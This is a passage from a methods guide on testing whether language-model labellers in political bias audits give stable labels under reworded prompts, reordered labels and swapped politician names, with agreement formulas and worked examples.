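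| Clause structure | Positive, neutral or negative: decide which of these describes the writer's attitude to Elena Marsh. |
| Verb to noun | Make a decision on whether the writer's attitude to Elena Marsh is positive, neutral or negative. |
| Synonyms | Determine whether the author's attitude towards Elena Marsh is positive, neutral or negative. |
| Synonyms, with an error | Determine whether the portrayal of Elena Marsh is positive, neutral or negative. |

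The last prompt does not belong in the test, because it asks about the portrayal and not about the writer's attitude.

People or models can write the paraphrases. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) used 20 prompts for each task, ten formal and ten conversational, with the same formatting and labelling criteria. One person wrote them all, which Liu notes probably understates how much prompts would vary between researchers. An auditor can reduce this problem by giving several colleagues the label definitions and asking each to write a prompt independently.

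The paraphrases also have to differ enough to test the labels, since ten near-copies will almost always produce the same label. Subasic and colleagues had a language model write four variants of each prompt. On average, two versions shared only 38% of their combined vocabulary.

The output instruction, including the names and order of the labels, should be identical in every prompt. Otherwise the effect of a change in format could be mistaken for an effect of wording. The reply should also appear in the same place in every prompt. In one prompt pair that Bellibatlu and colleagues used, the search query came almost halfway through one version and near the start of the other, so the two differed in layout as well as wording.

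However, fixing too much of the prompt makes the test meaningless. The Python Package Index (PyPI) page for *promptstability*, a free package for stability tests, gives an example that splits the prompt into a part that the software rewords and a fixed ending. The first part says only that the texts are news articles about the economy, while the ending contains the whole instruction to label them positive or negative. An auditor who copied this layout would never reword the question. Definitions and decision rules belong in the part that changes.

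### Checking that the paraphrases mean the same

Automatic similarity scores are the easiest check to run and the least useful. Subasic and colleagues measured how similar their prompts were using a program that converts sentences into numbers. The average similarity was 0.93 out of 1, but prompts with higher similarity did not produce more similar labels (the correlation was –0.11). Such a score may barely change when "any criticism" is replaced with "clear criticism", although the new wording would change the labels of many borderline replies.

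Bellibatlu and colleagues use a program to check that both prompts allow the same labels, that no label has switched direction, that the vocabulary belongs to the same concept, and that the prompts are not near-duplicates. The program catches serious mistakes, but they acknowledge that it can't establish that two prompts call for the same judgement.

Someone has to read the prompts to check that they differ only in wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two prompts ask a model which of two responses is better. The second drops the first's list of criteria, such as correctness and completeness, and adds an instruction to think step by step. If the verdicts differ, the cause could be the wording, the missing criteria or the extra reasoning.

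Weng and colleagues use the strictest check. Three annotators compare each rewritten policy with the original on six features, such as its scope, its exceptions and the level of risk that counts as a violation. They accept a rewrite only if all three agree that it preserves all six. About 97% passed at the first attempt, and the team regenerated the rest until they passed. For a political labelling prompt, the equivalent questions would be:

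- Does the label describe the text or the writer's attitude?
- Who or what is the target?
- How much criticism makes a reply negative?
- Does criticism attributed to opponents count?
- What happens to mixed replies and to replies that the rules don't cover?

### Computing agreement

Suppose *m* prompts each label the same *n* replies. The *pairwise agreement rate* (PAR) of two prompts, *p* and *q*, is the share of replies that they label identically:

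PAR(*p*, *q*) = (number of replies with the same label under *p* and *q*) / *n*

Liu computes this for all *m*(*m* – 1)/2 pairs of prompts and reports two summaries:

mean PAR = (sum of PAR over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

SD of PAR = √( sum of (PAR – mean PAR)² / (number of pairs – 1) )

The standard deviation helps reveal a single odd prompt. If nine of ten prompts agree with one another on 95% of replies but the tenth agrees with each of them on only 60%, the mean agreement is 0.88, which looks acceptable, but the standard deviation of 0.14 is a reason to check the individual pairs.

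For graded labels, such as a five-point scale, Liu also gives partial credit for near misses:

graded PAR(*p*, *q*) = 1 – (average distance between the two scores) / (largest possible distance)

Graded agreement rates can make labels look much more stable than exact rates do. In Liu's test on fact-checking labels, the exact rates ranged from 0.46 to 0.71 across prompt pairs, while the graded rates varied by only three percentage points. On a scale from –1 to +1, a change from neutral to negative counts as half agreement, even though it may be the change that creates a bias. An audit should therefore report the exact rate as well.

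A *flip rate* for each reply shows where the disagreement lies:

flip rate of a reply = 1 – (number of prompts that gave its most common label) / *m*

If a reply gets a neutral label with eight of eleven prompts and a negative label with the other three, its flip rate is 3/11, or 27%. The same calculation works for reruns of one prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports flip rates across reruns for individual questions, and for GPT-4o-mini they ranged from 0% on several questions to 46% on one about coding. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* instead measures instability with Gini impurity, which also depends on how the minority labels are divided.

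*Krippendorff's alpha* compares the disagreement between prompts with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 – *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σₖ *n*ᵢₖ(*m* – *n*ᵢₖ) / (*m*(*m* – 1))

*D*ₑ = Σₖ *N*ₖ(*N* – *N*ₖ) / (*N*(*N* – 1))

Here *n*ᵢₖ is the number of prompts that gave reply *i* the label *k*, *N*ₖ is the number of times label *k* occurs across all prompts and replies, and *N* = *nm* is the total number of labels. The observed disagreement, *D*ₒ, is 1 minus the mean PAR. The expected disagreement, *D*ₑ, is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the pool differ. These formulas weight all disagreements equally. For numeric scales, both quantities can instead weight each disagreement by the squared distance between the labels, so that a disagreement between positive and negative counts four times as much as one between positive and neutral.

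A *bootstrap interval* shows how much a figure depends on the particular sample. The auditor draws *n* replies at random from the sample of *n*, allowing repeats, recomputes the figure, and does this a few thousand times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Each drawn reply must keep all its labels, because they are not independent. Bellibatlu and colleagues resample whole items for this reason. In an audit with many replies about each politician, it is better to draw whole politicians for the same reason, since replies about one person tend to repeat the same facts and their labels may flip together.

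### Why 92% agreement can give an alpha of 0.29

Suppose two prompts label 100 replies as negative or not negative:

| | Prompt 2: negative | Prompt 2: not negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt 1: negative** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Prompt 1: not negative** | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| **Total** | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The prompts agree on 92 replies, so PAR is 0.92 and *D*ₒ is 0.08. Among the 200 labels, 12 are negative and 188 are not, which gives:

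*D*ₑ = (12 × 188 + 188 × 12) / (200 × 199) = 0.113

α = 1 – 0.08 / 0.113 = 0.29

Because negative labels are so rare, two prompts that assigned them at random at the same rate would agree on about 89% of replies. The actual prompts agree on 92%, which is only 29% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If half of all labels had been negative, the same eight disagreements would have given an alpha of 0.84, because chance agreement would have been only about 50%.

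Audits that ask neutral questions often produce mostly neutral labels. The bias score then depends on the few labels that aren't neutral, which in the example are the unstable ones. Ten replies got a negative label from at least one prompt, but only two got one from both. When one prompt gives a negative label, the other does too a third of the time. The other 90 replies are easy to label, so they raise the agreement rate, but they don't make the negative labels any more trustworthy.

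A low alpha based on so few negative labels is imprecise. Resampling the 100 replies gives a 95% interval from roughly –0.05 to 0.6, so agreement between the prompts could be anywhere from no better than chance to moderate. A larger sample, or one with extra negative replies, would give a more precise estimate. If every label is neutral, alpha is undefined because the expected disagreement is zero. An audit should therefore report the agreement rate, alpha and the number of replies under each label.

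### The Prompt Stability Score

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026) turned this kind of test into a standard procedure in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* and wrote a PyPI package for it. They adapted the way researchers check agreement between human coders, treating each run of a prompt, or each paraphrase, as a rater. The Prompt Stability Score is Krippendorff's alpha across these raters. They tried it on twelve labelling tasks from six datasets, including tweets about Donald Trump, British party manifestos and news articles.

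The within-prompt score is based on running the same prompt 30 times on up to 500 texts. After each run, the software computes alpha across all runs so far, which lets the auditor see when it levels off. It also computes alpha between each run and the previous one, which reveals sudden changes. On most of the tasks, the cumulative score quickly settled at a high level, so a routine audit can usually stop well before 30 runs.

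The score between prompts uses paraphrases from PEGASUS, a separate model for rewriting text, which produces looser paraphrases at higher temperatures. Barrie and colleagues used 25 PEGASUS temperatures from 0.1 to 5.0, with ten paraphrases at each, and kept the labeller's temperature at 0.1. At each temperature, the original prompt and its ten paraphrases are treated as eleven raters, and one alpha is calculated from their labels. The low temperatures imitate the wording another researcher might choose, while the high ones are a stress test with prompts that may no longer make sense, so an average over the whole range is a poor measure of how labels hold up under ordinary rewording.

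Barrie and colleagues use an alpha of 0.8 as a reference point. If alpha stays above 0.8 up to a paraphraser temperature of about 2, they suggest checking accuracy next. If it doesn't, they suggest inspecting the paraphrases, clarifying the criteria, reconsidering the concept or trying another model. The figure comes from work on human coders, and they call it a heuristic, not a pass mark. It can't be a pass mark for a bias audit, because alpha can exceed 0.8 even when a few labels flip and all the flips affect the same party, and a lower alpha may do no harm if the flips cancel out.

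A low score can also come from malformed output, such as a sentence where the prompt required a number. Barrie and colleagues remove these outputs, equalise the number of labels per run or temperature, and recompute the score. Scores rose sharply on a task with numeric codes for survey answers, which suggests that malformed output had lowered them. They changed little on a task that asked the model to guess votes from voter profiles with very little detail, so the task itself was probably the cause of the low scores.

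An audit should not report only the filtered score, because a labeller that can't label a reply is also unreliable. Weng and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash's excess flip rate was 7.6% when they left out malformed verdicts and 26.6% when they counted each one as a flip.

Testing labels this way costs little. The full set of experiments used about 3.1 million labels from GPT-3.5 and cost roughly $158. Labelling a random 2% of the data cost about $3 and was enough to recover the basic trends for most datasets, but an audit needs more than that to get a usable interval for each party. A test that labels 400 replies with five runs of the original prompt and one run of each of ten paraphrases needs 6,000 labels. If each prompt and reply together take up 900 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), the test would cost about $3 at the GPT-3.5 price and about $14 at the price Barrie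 and colleagues list for GPT-4o.

The formula for *D*ₒ in the paper's appendix omits the division by *m* – 1, so it is correct only for two raters. The main text describes a bootstrap that resamples texts when comparing paraphrases, but the appendix and the software resample single labels. This breaks up each text's labels, so the interval does not show how the score would vary with a different sample of texts. Anyone reusing the method would do better to compute the interval separately, using the saved labels and resampling whole texts.

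The starting prompt can also lower the score. For news articles, Barrie and colleagues asked the model to label the sentiment "as positive or negative", but the fixed ending of the prompt also offered a neutral label. That contradiction may explain some of the instability they found on news, and every close paraphrase would repeat it.

### Whether the paraphrases change the question

Some paraphrases ask a slightly different question, so a good labeller should give a different answer. Barrie and colleagues accept that their looser paraphrases drift, but argue that the pattern across temperatures helps to distinguish this problem from fragile labelling. If agreement falls only once the prompts are visibly garbled, the cause is probably bad instructions. If it already falls at low temperatures, where the prompts are coherent and close to the original, the labelling is fragile. They also note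 that automatic paraphrasing prevents researchers from hand-picking the variants that agree. Auditors can still edit bad paraphrases, but they should publish the edited list.

This reply is only partly convincing, because a close paraphrase can change the question even when people have checked it. For example, Subasic and colleagues print a pair of prompts in which one asks whether a response is "understandable" and the other asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense but intelligible response would deserve a yes to the first and perhaps a no to the second.

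Subasic and colleagues had ten annotators rate 650 items under the same reworded instructions as the models. The annotators' alpha was 0.63, which is a fairer benchmark for a labeller than a perfect 1. The language models agreed with themselves across wordings less than the annotators agreed with one another. This comparison favoured the models, because the human figure also includes differences between individual people.

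Changed labels are a problem for an audit under either explanation. If two prompts that both looked like fair measures of sentiment give different bias scores, "sentiment" was too vague a description of what the audit measured. When the paraphrases differ in meaning, the auditor should add a rule that settles which meaning applies and run the test again. When they mean the same thing, the only remedy may be to use another labeller.

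### Reading the flips and comparing the sides

The auditor should read the replies with the highest flip rates and sort them into clear and ambiguous cases. Weng and colleagues did this with existing human labels, treating an item as ambiguous when its label depended on whether annotators applied a strict or a lenient standard. The auditor should expect some instability on ambiguous items, but a flip on a clear item after an equivalent rewrite is a measurement failure. In one case, a model changed its verdict on a clear item after Weng and colleagues moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy.

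Törnberg advises validating a labeller separately on subsets of the data where its performance may vary, such as different languages. In a political audit, the obvious subsets are the parties, so the auditor should compute the agreement rate, the flip rates and alpha for each one. Alpha should be compared with caution, because a party with fewer negative replies can have a lower alpha even if the labeller is equally consistent on both parties.

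Even when agreement and alpha are the same for both parties, rewording the prompt can change the audit's result. Suppose that in the example above, 50 of the 100 replies are about Party A and 50 are about Party B. Of the two replies that both prompts labelled negative, one is about each party. All four replies that only Prompt 1 labelled negative are about Party A, and all four that only Prompt 2 labelled negative are about Party B. The two prompts then agree on 92% of replies for each party, with the same alpha. But Prompt 1 labels 10% of replies about Party A and 2% of those about Party B negative, while Prompt 2 does the reverse, so the choice of prompt decides which party the audited model appears to disfavour.

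Agreement measures ignore the direction of label changes, so they can miss a shift for or against one party. The auditor should also count, for each party and each pair of prompts, how many labels became more positive and how many became more negative. Recomputing the bias score under every prompt then shows whether the conclusion holds. Finding errors that all the prompts share requires other tests, such as swapping party names in the replies.

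### Changing the order, names, scale and role

Some changes to a prompt go beyond paraphrase and are worth testing in separate runs. The order of the labels is the easiest to test. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, reverse and shuffle the categories in a codebook and measure how many labels stay the same. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, repeated this test on news reports of political events, using four small open models. Reversing the order of the entries in their most detailed codebook changed 21.2% of the labels but barely changed accuracy (61.9% before, 62.5% after), so checking accuracy alone would have missed the effect.

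A labeller may follow the everyday meaning of "negative" and ignore the definition in the prompt. To test for this, Halterman and Keith replace each label name with a neutral one, such as "LABEL_1", and leave the definitions unchanged. In a harder version, they swap the names, so that each definition carries the name of another category. A labeller that follows the definitions should do well on both tests. The tests are especially useful when an audit departs from ordinary usage, for instance by treating criticism attributed to opponents as neutral. The auditor has to change every mention of the old names. A study by He and colleagues left some in its prompts, and they caution that the poor results may partly reflect contradictory instructions.

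Reversing a numeric scale tests whether the labeller tends to pick certain numbers regardless of what they mean. If "1" means wholly favourable and the labeller tends to pick low numbers, the replies will look too favourable on the original scale and too unfavourable on the reversed one. The auditor must convert the reversed scores back before comparing them. In an earlier version of *JudgeSense*, which its authors withdrew, one prompt inverted the meaning of the answers, which inflated the measured disagreement for every model.

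In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, adding a role such as "You are an expert political scientist" had only a small effect on agreement with human coders, but a role can still change individual labels. It may also change the standard the model applies, since an expert might read more into a text than an ordinary reader would. A role therefore belongs in a separate run from the paraphrases. Weng and colleagues also added irrelevant details to their policies, such as version numbers and review notes. These should have had no effect, but they changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the model.

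The last run should deliberately change the prompt's meaning, because a labeller that ignored the prompt would pass every stability test. Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one and checked that verdicts moved from "unsafe" to "safe". Nearly all the verdicts that changed moved in that direction. In a political audit, the auditor could raise the threshold for a negative label from "any criticism" to "mostly criticism", which should reduce the number of negative labels for both parties. If the number hardly falls even though many replies contain only brief criticism, the labeller is not following the definition.

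## How far labels move when the wording changes

In the benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, switching between two equivalent prompts changed the labels of between less than 1% and 44% of items, depending on the model and the task. The effect of rewording also depends heavily on how many texts lie close to the boundary between two labels.

### Why a label flips

An LLM labeller generates a label the same way it generates any other text, by computing a probability for each possible next token and outputting one of them. These probabilities depend on the whole prompt, so, as Barrie and colleagues explain, a small rewording can change what counts as evidence or how strict the criteria seem. The most likely label changes only if another label becomes more probable.

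Suppose a labeller chooses between "negative" and "neutral". It gives "negative" a probability of 52% for a hedged reply about Elena Marsh and 98% for a reply that plainly attacks her. If a rewording cuts the odds of "negative" by a fifth for both replies, the hedged reply drops to 46% and becomes neutral, while the hostile one drops to 97.5% and stays negative. With this rewording, every reply that started between 50% and 56% would flip to neutral.

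Sampling adds changes of its own. Unless the temperature is zero, the model sometimes outputs a less likely token, and the temperature *T* determines how often:

odds of the label in the output = (odds before sampling)^(1/*T*)

Barrie and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.1, which turns the hedged reply's odds of 52 to 48 into about 2.2 to 1. The labeller would still call that reply neutral in roughly 31% of identical reruns, while the hostile reply's label would almost never change.

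Reruns can produce different labels even at a temperature of zero. Computers round the results of long sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how this affects commercial services, where a server processes several users' requests as a batch and the batch size can change the order of the calculations. The label can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service.

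This noise is usually small. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured it for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems. With a common low-precision number format, the probability of the most likely token varied across batch sizes with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. That can change a label when two options are nearly tied, but rarely otherwise. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that hardware noise matters for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly affects those close to 0 or 1. A labeller that reasons before answering is more sensitive to this noise, because one changed word can redirect the rest of its reasoning.

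Wording, sampling and hardware all affect the same borderline texts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* used ten questions to compare two prompts that it presents as equivalent in meaning, with 20 runs per prompt. The second prompt made verdicts less consistent mainly on questions that were already borderline under the first. It also reversed the majority verdict on two questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini.

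### Labels about politicians

Cuellar, Moreno-Martinez and colleagues (2025; journal version February 2026), in *Trusting CHATGPT*, tested the effect of rewording prompts on a subject close to that of a political audit. GPT-4o mini labelled 100,000 Spanish comments about four Latin American presidents as positive, negative or neutral. It labelled the full set ten times, each time with a slightly different prompt. Some prompts changed the vocabulary, sentence structure or grammatical mood, and others lacked proper grammar.

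The researchers used chi-square tests to check whether pairs of prompts produced different proportions of each label. The proportions differed significantly for most pairs, but not for one pair with very similar structure.

With 100,000 labels per prompt, however, a difference of about half a percentage point in the share of one label is statistically significant, so a significant result is little indication of how far the labels moved. The tests also compare only totals, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out.

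The share of comments that changed label is a more useful figure. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the study by a company that sells AI services, reports that pairs of prompts gave the same label for 91–98% of comments, so 2–9% changed. It also reports that one ungrammatical prompt produced unusable answers for 1.1% of comments. These figures are second-hand and only a rough guide. Each prompt ran only once, so some of the changes may be noise that rerunning the same prompt would also have produced.

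Barrie and colleagues tested more kinds of text. Their six datasets were tweets by US senators, *New York Times* articles, British party manifestos, tweets about US politics, answers to a British survey and profiles of American voters. Each dataset had two labelling tasks, usually an easier and a harder one.

On seven of these twelve tasks, alpha fell quickly below 0.8 or varied widely even when the paraphrases stayed close to the original prompt. The seven included both tasks on stance towards Donald Trump and both on the tone of news articles. The labels were steadier when the model guessed a senator's party or placed a manifesto on a left–right scale. If two labels are equally common, an alpha of 0.8 means that two prompts disagree on about 10% of texts, so the Trump result is close to the upper end of the range for the Latin American presidents.

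The wording of the Trump prompt may be part of the problem. The model has to label the "stance" a political scientist would see in the tweet, but it can only choose "negative" or "positive", and the prompt defines neither. Since a tweet's tone can differ from its stance, a paraphrase of the prompt could easily change the label. A prompt with clear rules might have produced more stable labels.

### Twenty ways to ask the same question

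Liu measured how much equivalent prompts affect accuracy as well as agreement. One task was to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a number or a location. Across 20 prompts at a temperature of zero, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%. The range was wider for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 39.2% to 75.6%.

GPT-4o mini was most accurate when told to "identify the type of answer the question is expecting" and least accurate when asked what kind of answer "someone" who poses the question is expecting. A researcher who tested only one prompt could have reported very different accuracies depending on which of these they chose. Always choosing formal or conversational wording would not have helped much, because accuracy averaged 73.7% with formal prompts and 69.9% with conversational ones, and varied far more within each group.

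On average, GPT-4o mini's labels under two of the prompts agreed only 71% of the time. The task was to sort questions into six distinct categories, which should be easier than labelling how a politician is portrayed.

Liu's other task was to rate 1,200 fact-checked statements on a six-step scale of truthfulness. The choice of prompt seemed to matter much less here. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, GPT-4o mini scored between 0.755 and 0.770 with every prompt. Liu concludes that labels are steadier when a model can rely on factual knowledge than when it has to interpret a text.

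The results support only the weaker conclusion that the average distance from the correct rating stayed steady across prompts. The same statement often received different ratings under different prompts, and exact accuracy was only about 30%. The partial-credit measure also leaves little room for variation. If the six ratings are evenly spaced, a labeller that gave every statement the same middle rating would score 0.70, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B's average of 0.709.

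### Newer labelling models

Most of these results come from old models. Barrie and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for their main runs. In an appendix, they repeated the four least stable tasks with GPT-4o mini, after excluding problems caused by malformed output. The newer model gave more stable labels for both news tasks and for the Trump task with a neutral option. It did no better at guessing votes from voter profiles with little information.

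The broadest test of recent models is the benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, which covers 25 labelling models, none of them from OpenAI. One task asks whether a statement is true. In one pair of prompts, for example, the first asks whether the statement is "factually correct" and the second whether it is "accurate", and the instruction to answer yes or no is also worded slightly differently. Another asks for a rating of a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The table shows how often seven of the models gave the same answer twice:

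| Labelling model | True or false: same prompt | True or false: reworded | Rating 1–5: same prompt | Rating 1–5: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 97.6% | 90.2% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0% | 96.0% | 91.6% | 73.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 94.8% | 90.4% | 83.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 91.6% | 98.6% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.2% | 90.4% | 74.2% | 72.0% |
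| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 88.4% | 100% | 66.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.0% | 88.0% | 67.0% | 61.6% |

Recent models still change their labels when the wording changes, but the best of them rarely do so on true-or-false questions. Ratings are far less stable. Across all the models with sufficiently consistent reruns, rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points more than an identical rerun did on coherence ratings, by about 6 points more on true-or-false questions, and by 3 to 5 points more on two tasks that asked which of two texts was better. Models from one company tend to share weaknesses, and once Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for this, only the effects on coherence ratings and true-or-false questions were clearly larger than their threshold of 2 points.

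Measuring only the agreement lost to rewording can make a noisy model look good. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost only about 2 points on coherence, but its labels already differed between reruns of the same prompt on a quarter of the summaries. Among three Qwen3 models, the largest lost the most agreement on coherence relative to its own reruns, yet its labels agreed across wordings on 70% of summaries, compared with 56% for the smallest. Agreement across wordings is the first measure of interest to an auditor who wants to know whether a colleague's prompt would have given the same labels.

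Weng and colleagues found effects of similar size in safety verdicts. For Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini Flash, rewording a policy changed between 3.5% and 7.6% more verdicts than rerunning the same wording did. Reruns were almost perfectly consistent for Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash, so nearly all of their changed verdicts came from the rewording.

*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (November 2026) tested six low-cost models on customer-support dialogues. It switched the labelling rules between English and Korean, and separately changed their clause structure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the fewest label flips both when the language changed and when the Korean rules changed structure. However, Claude models wrote all the test materials, which may have given Sonnet an advantage, and no person reviewed the materials before the test.

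Stable labels can also mean that a model is ignoring its instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of a grading rule for 1,000 health conversations while keeping the chatbot's response fixed. The verdict should have reversed too, but did so for only 17% of the responses written by one model and 32% of those written by another.

### What makes labels more or less stable

Missing information is the most obvious cause of unstable labels. Barrie and colleagues asked language models to guess how a person voted from profiles that either included or omitted party and ideology. Only the version that omitted them was among the seven unstable outcomes, and it was also the least consistent when the same prompt was run repeatedly. GPT-4o mini did no better on this version, so a better labeller may not help when the text contains too little evidence. A reply that gives only a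 politician's office and date of birth poses the same problem if the labeller has to choose between favourable and unfavourable.

Shorter texts are not necessarily easier to label consistently. Barrie and colleagues expected short news articles to be easier to label than the full set, but both tasks were unstable, and labels for the short articles took more reruns to stabilise. A short text can be easy to label when it states an explicit verdict, whereas a long text that balances praise and criticism remains close to the boundary between labels.

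Vague concepts also make labels less stable. Coherence was the least stable task for 14 of the 16 models that Bellibatlu and colleagues could compare on all four tasks. The coherence task's five possible answers, instead of two, explain only part of this, because coherence still showed the largest effect after they merged the ratings into two groups. Few of the models were accurate on it either. "Favourable" and "balanced" are similarly vague unless the prompt gives rules for them.

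It is less clear how a neutral label affects stability. The Trump labels were unstable both with a neutral option and without it, even though Barrie and colleagues had removed the tweets with no stance from the two-label version. In principle, a neutral label could make labels less stable, because it replaces one boundary between positive and negative with two, and hedged texts tend to lie near one of them. But without a neutral label, each flip moves the score by two steps instead of one.

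Human coders' labels would also shift somewhat when the wording changes. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open models the same modified instructions for labelling offensiveness and emotion. Both groups changed their answers when the label set changed, for example when synonyms replaced the original labels. Typos and reversed label order affected the models more than the people. Answers that shift when the labels are changed may therefore reflect a real difference in the question, while a shift caused by reordering is more likely to be a fault of the labeller.

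### Human-written texts and model replies

The studies by Barrie, Liu, Cuellar, Li and their colleagues used human-written texts or, for the voter profiles, descriptions based on survey data. *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the study of health conversations and some of Bellibatlu and colleagues' tasks used model-written text, but their labels do not concern politicians or parties. Nobody appears to have published a large paraphrase test on language models' replies about political targets.

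IssueBench comes closest to measuring how much labels change with prompt wording. It tested eight prompts for labelling the same 500 replies about political issues, but the prompts differed in more than wording, and the published scores show how accuracy varied without showing how many labels changed.

Recent audits of model replies have checked their labellers without varying the wording of the labelling prompt. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which examines how models treat countries in international conflicts, used Claude Opus 4.5 to score pairs of replies from 0 to 3 on five kinds of bias. It compared the scores with those of a second labelling model and of human annotators, and hid the countries' names as a further check. It did not test other wordings of the prompt, although its numeric scale resembles the ratings that proved least stable elsewhere. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested four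 labellers by altering the spelling and punctuation of the model replies they labelled.

Results from tweets and comments may not carry over to chatbot replies. Chatbots write in full sentences with little slang or irony, which should make their text easier to label. But they also hedge more than people who post about politics, and a hedged reply is more likely to fall near the boundary between two labels.

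If the provider of the labelling model reports token probabilities, an auditor can use them to find the replies whose labels are most likely to flip when the prompt wording changes. These are replies whose leading label has a probability of, say, 50–60%, and counting them for each party shows where a change of wording could matter most. This works best when the model labels replies without reasoning first, because after reasoning it may assign nearly all the probability to one label, even if another run would have reached a different one.

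## Testing for errors that favour one political side

A labeller can return the same labels under every prompt wording and still make errors that favour one party. For example, it might label any mention of an inquiry as criticism when the minister belongs to Party A, but as a statement of fact when the minister belongs to Party B. Rewording the prompt won't reveal this error, because the labeller makes it under every wording.

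Directional errors like this harm an audit more than random ones because collecting more replies does not reduce them. Suppose a labeller moves 10% of all labels by one step at random, half of them up and half down. With 1,000 replies per party, these random errors will usually change the gap between the parties by less than 0.03, and with 100,000 by less than 0.003. But an error that lowers only Party A's labels shifts the gap by the same amount at any sample size.

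Errors that favour one political side may come from a politician's name, a hint about who wrote the text, or the text's political content, and each possible cause needs its own test.

### Swapping the politician's name

The most direct test is to put different names into the same text and see whether the label changes. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, did this with 450 sentences from European news outlets, split equally between positive, neutral and negative sentiment towards the person named. They inserted each of 1,319 politicians' names into every sentence and had seven models label the sentiment towards that politician in six languages, producing nearly 25 million labels.

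Each sentence had to make sense with any name inserted. The researchers rejected one about Angela Merkel's coalition talks with Germany's Social Democrats, because a foreign politician could not have held them, and another that identified its target as director of the International Monetary Fund. They also wrote a male and a female version of each sentence. Chatbot replies about politicians contain many offices, dates and laws that fit only one person, so an auditor will have to discard or edit many of them. Even a sentence that passes the check can become odd when the name changes. For example, one accepted sentence mentions a recommendation that Mussolini and Hitler develop closer ties. If Jacinda Ardern's name replaces Mussolini's, the label might change because the sentence is absurd rather than because of her politics.

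To measure how much the labels depended on the name, Elbouanani and colleagues used *entropy*, which is 0 when a sentence gets the same label with every name and rises as the labels become more mixed. Their inconsistency score is the average over all *m* sentences:

inconsistency = (1/*m*) Σᵢ *H*ᵢ, where *H*ᵢ = –Σₖ *p*ᵢₖ log₂ *p*ᵢₖ

Here *p*ᵢₖ is the share of names with which sentence *i* gets label *k*. A sentence that is neutral with 90% of names and negative with 10% has an entropy of 0.47. All 42 combinations of model and language scored above zero.

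The researchers also averaged the labels by political alignment to see which side the errors favoured, which entropy does not show. Politicians of the left, centre-left and centre got more positive labels than those of the right and far right for the same sentences. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. They were also larger for the bigger versions of Qwen and Llama than for the smaller ones, so a more capable model does not necessarily label more fairly.

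One of the seven models was GPT-4o-mini, which Rozado's audit used to label replies. In English, it gave more positive labels to politicians from left-libertarian parties and more negative labels to those from right-authoritarian ones. This kind of error would exaggerate the left-leaning gap Rozado reported. The result does not show how much of the gap is false, because a long reply contains far more evidence than one news sentence. A swap test on Rozado's published replies would give a better estimate.

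Elbouanani and colleagues then replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. Most of the differences between alignments disappeared, which is good evidence that political associations caused them. Some of the remaining differences came from gender and origin. Invented women scored +0.03 on average and invented men –0.01, and several of the lowest-scoring names were Russian. Because 90% of the far-right politicians in the study were men, gender may explain a little of the original gap. A swap test should therefore match the names on gender and country.

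The labelling prompt in this study contained nine worked examples that named real people. The three negative examples were all about politicians right of centre, one about Marine Le Pen and two about Angela Merkel. This may have taught the models to expect criticism of the right, and using invented names would remove that risk.

A changed label is not always a mistake. An informed reader may take "He has once again shown his deep respect for the press" literally when it is about one politician and as sarcasm when it is about another. Chatbots seldom write sarcastically about politicians, so sarcasm is less likely to justify a changed label for their replies than for news commentary.

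### Hiding the target

An auditor can also remove the name and see whether the labels change. *Poli-Bias* used this method to check its judge, Claude Opus 4.5. The judge compares replies to two versions of an imagined attack, with the aggressor and victim countries swapped, and scores the difference in treatment from 0 to 15. The researchers replaced the country names with "Country X" and "Country Y" in 1,050 pairs of replies and had the judge score them again.

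When the researchers replaced only the names, GLM-4.7, the study's second judge, could still identify both countries in about 44% of the pairs about countries in conflict or political tension. This fell to about 10% after they also replaced or removed nationalities, capitals, leaders and characteristic places. For a reply about a politician, the auditor would also have to hide the party, the office and any well-known law or scandal.

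Masking lowered scores by an average of 0.20 points more for countries in conflict or tension than for fictional ones. This is small on a 15-point scale, and the ranking of the audited models did not change. But it is larger relative to the study's main result, which is the difference in scores between countries in conflict or tension and a control group of fictional and uncontested countries. That difference ranged from 0.50 to 2.11 points across the audited models, so a shift of 0.20 is about a tenth of the largest difference and two-fifths of the smallest.

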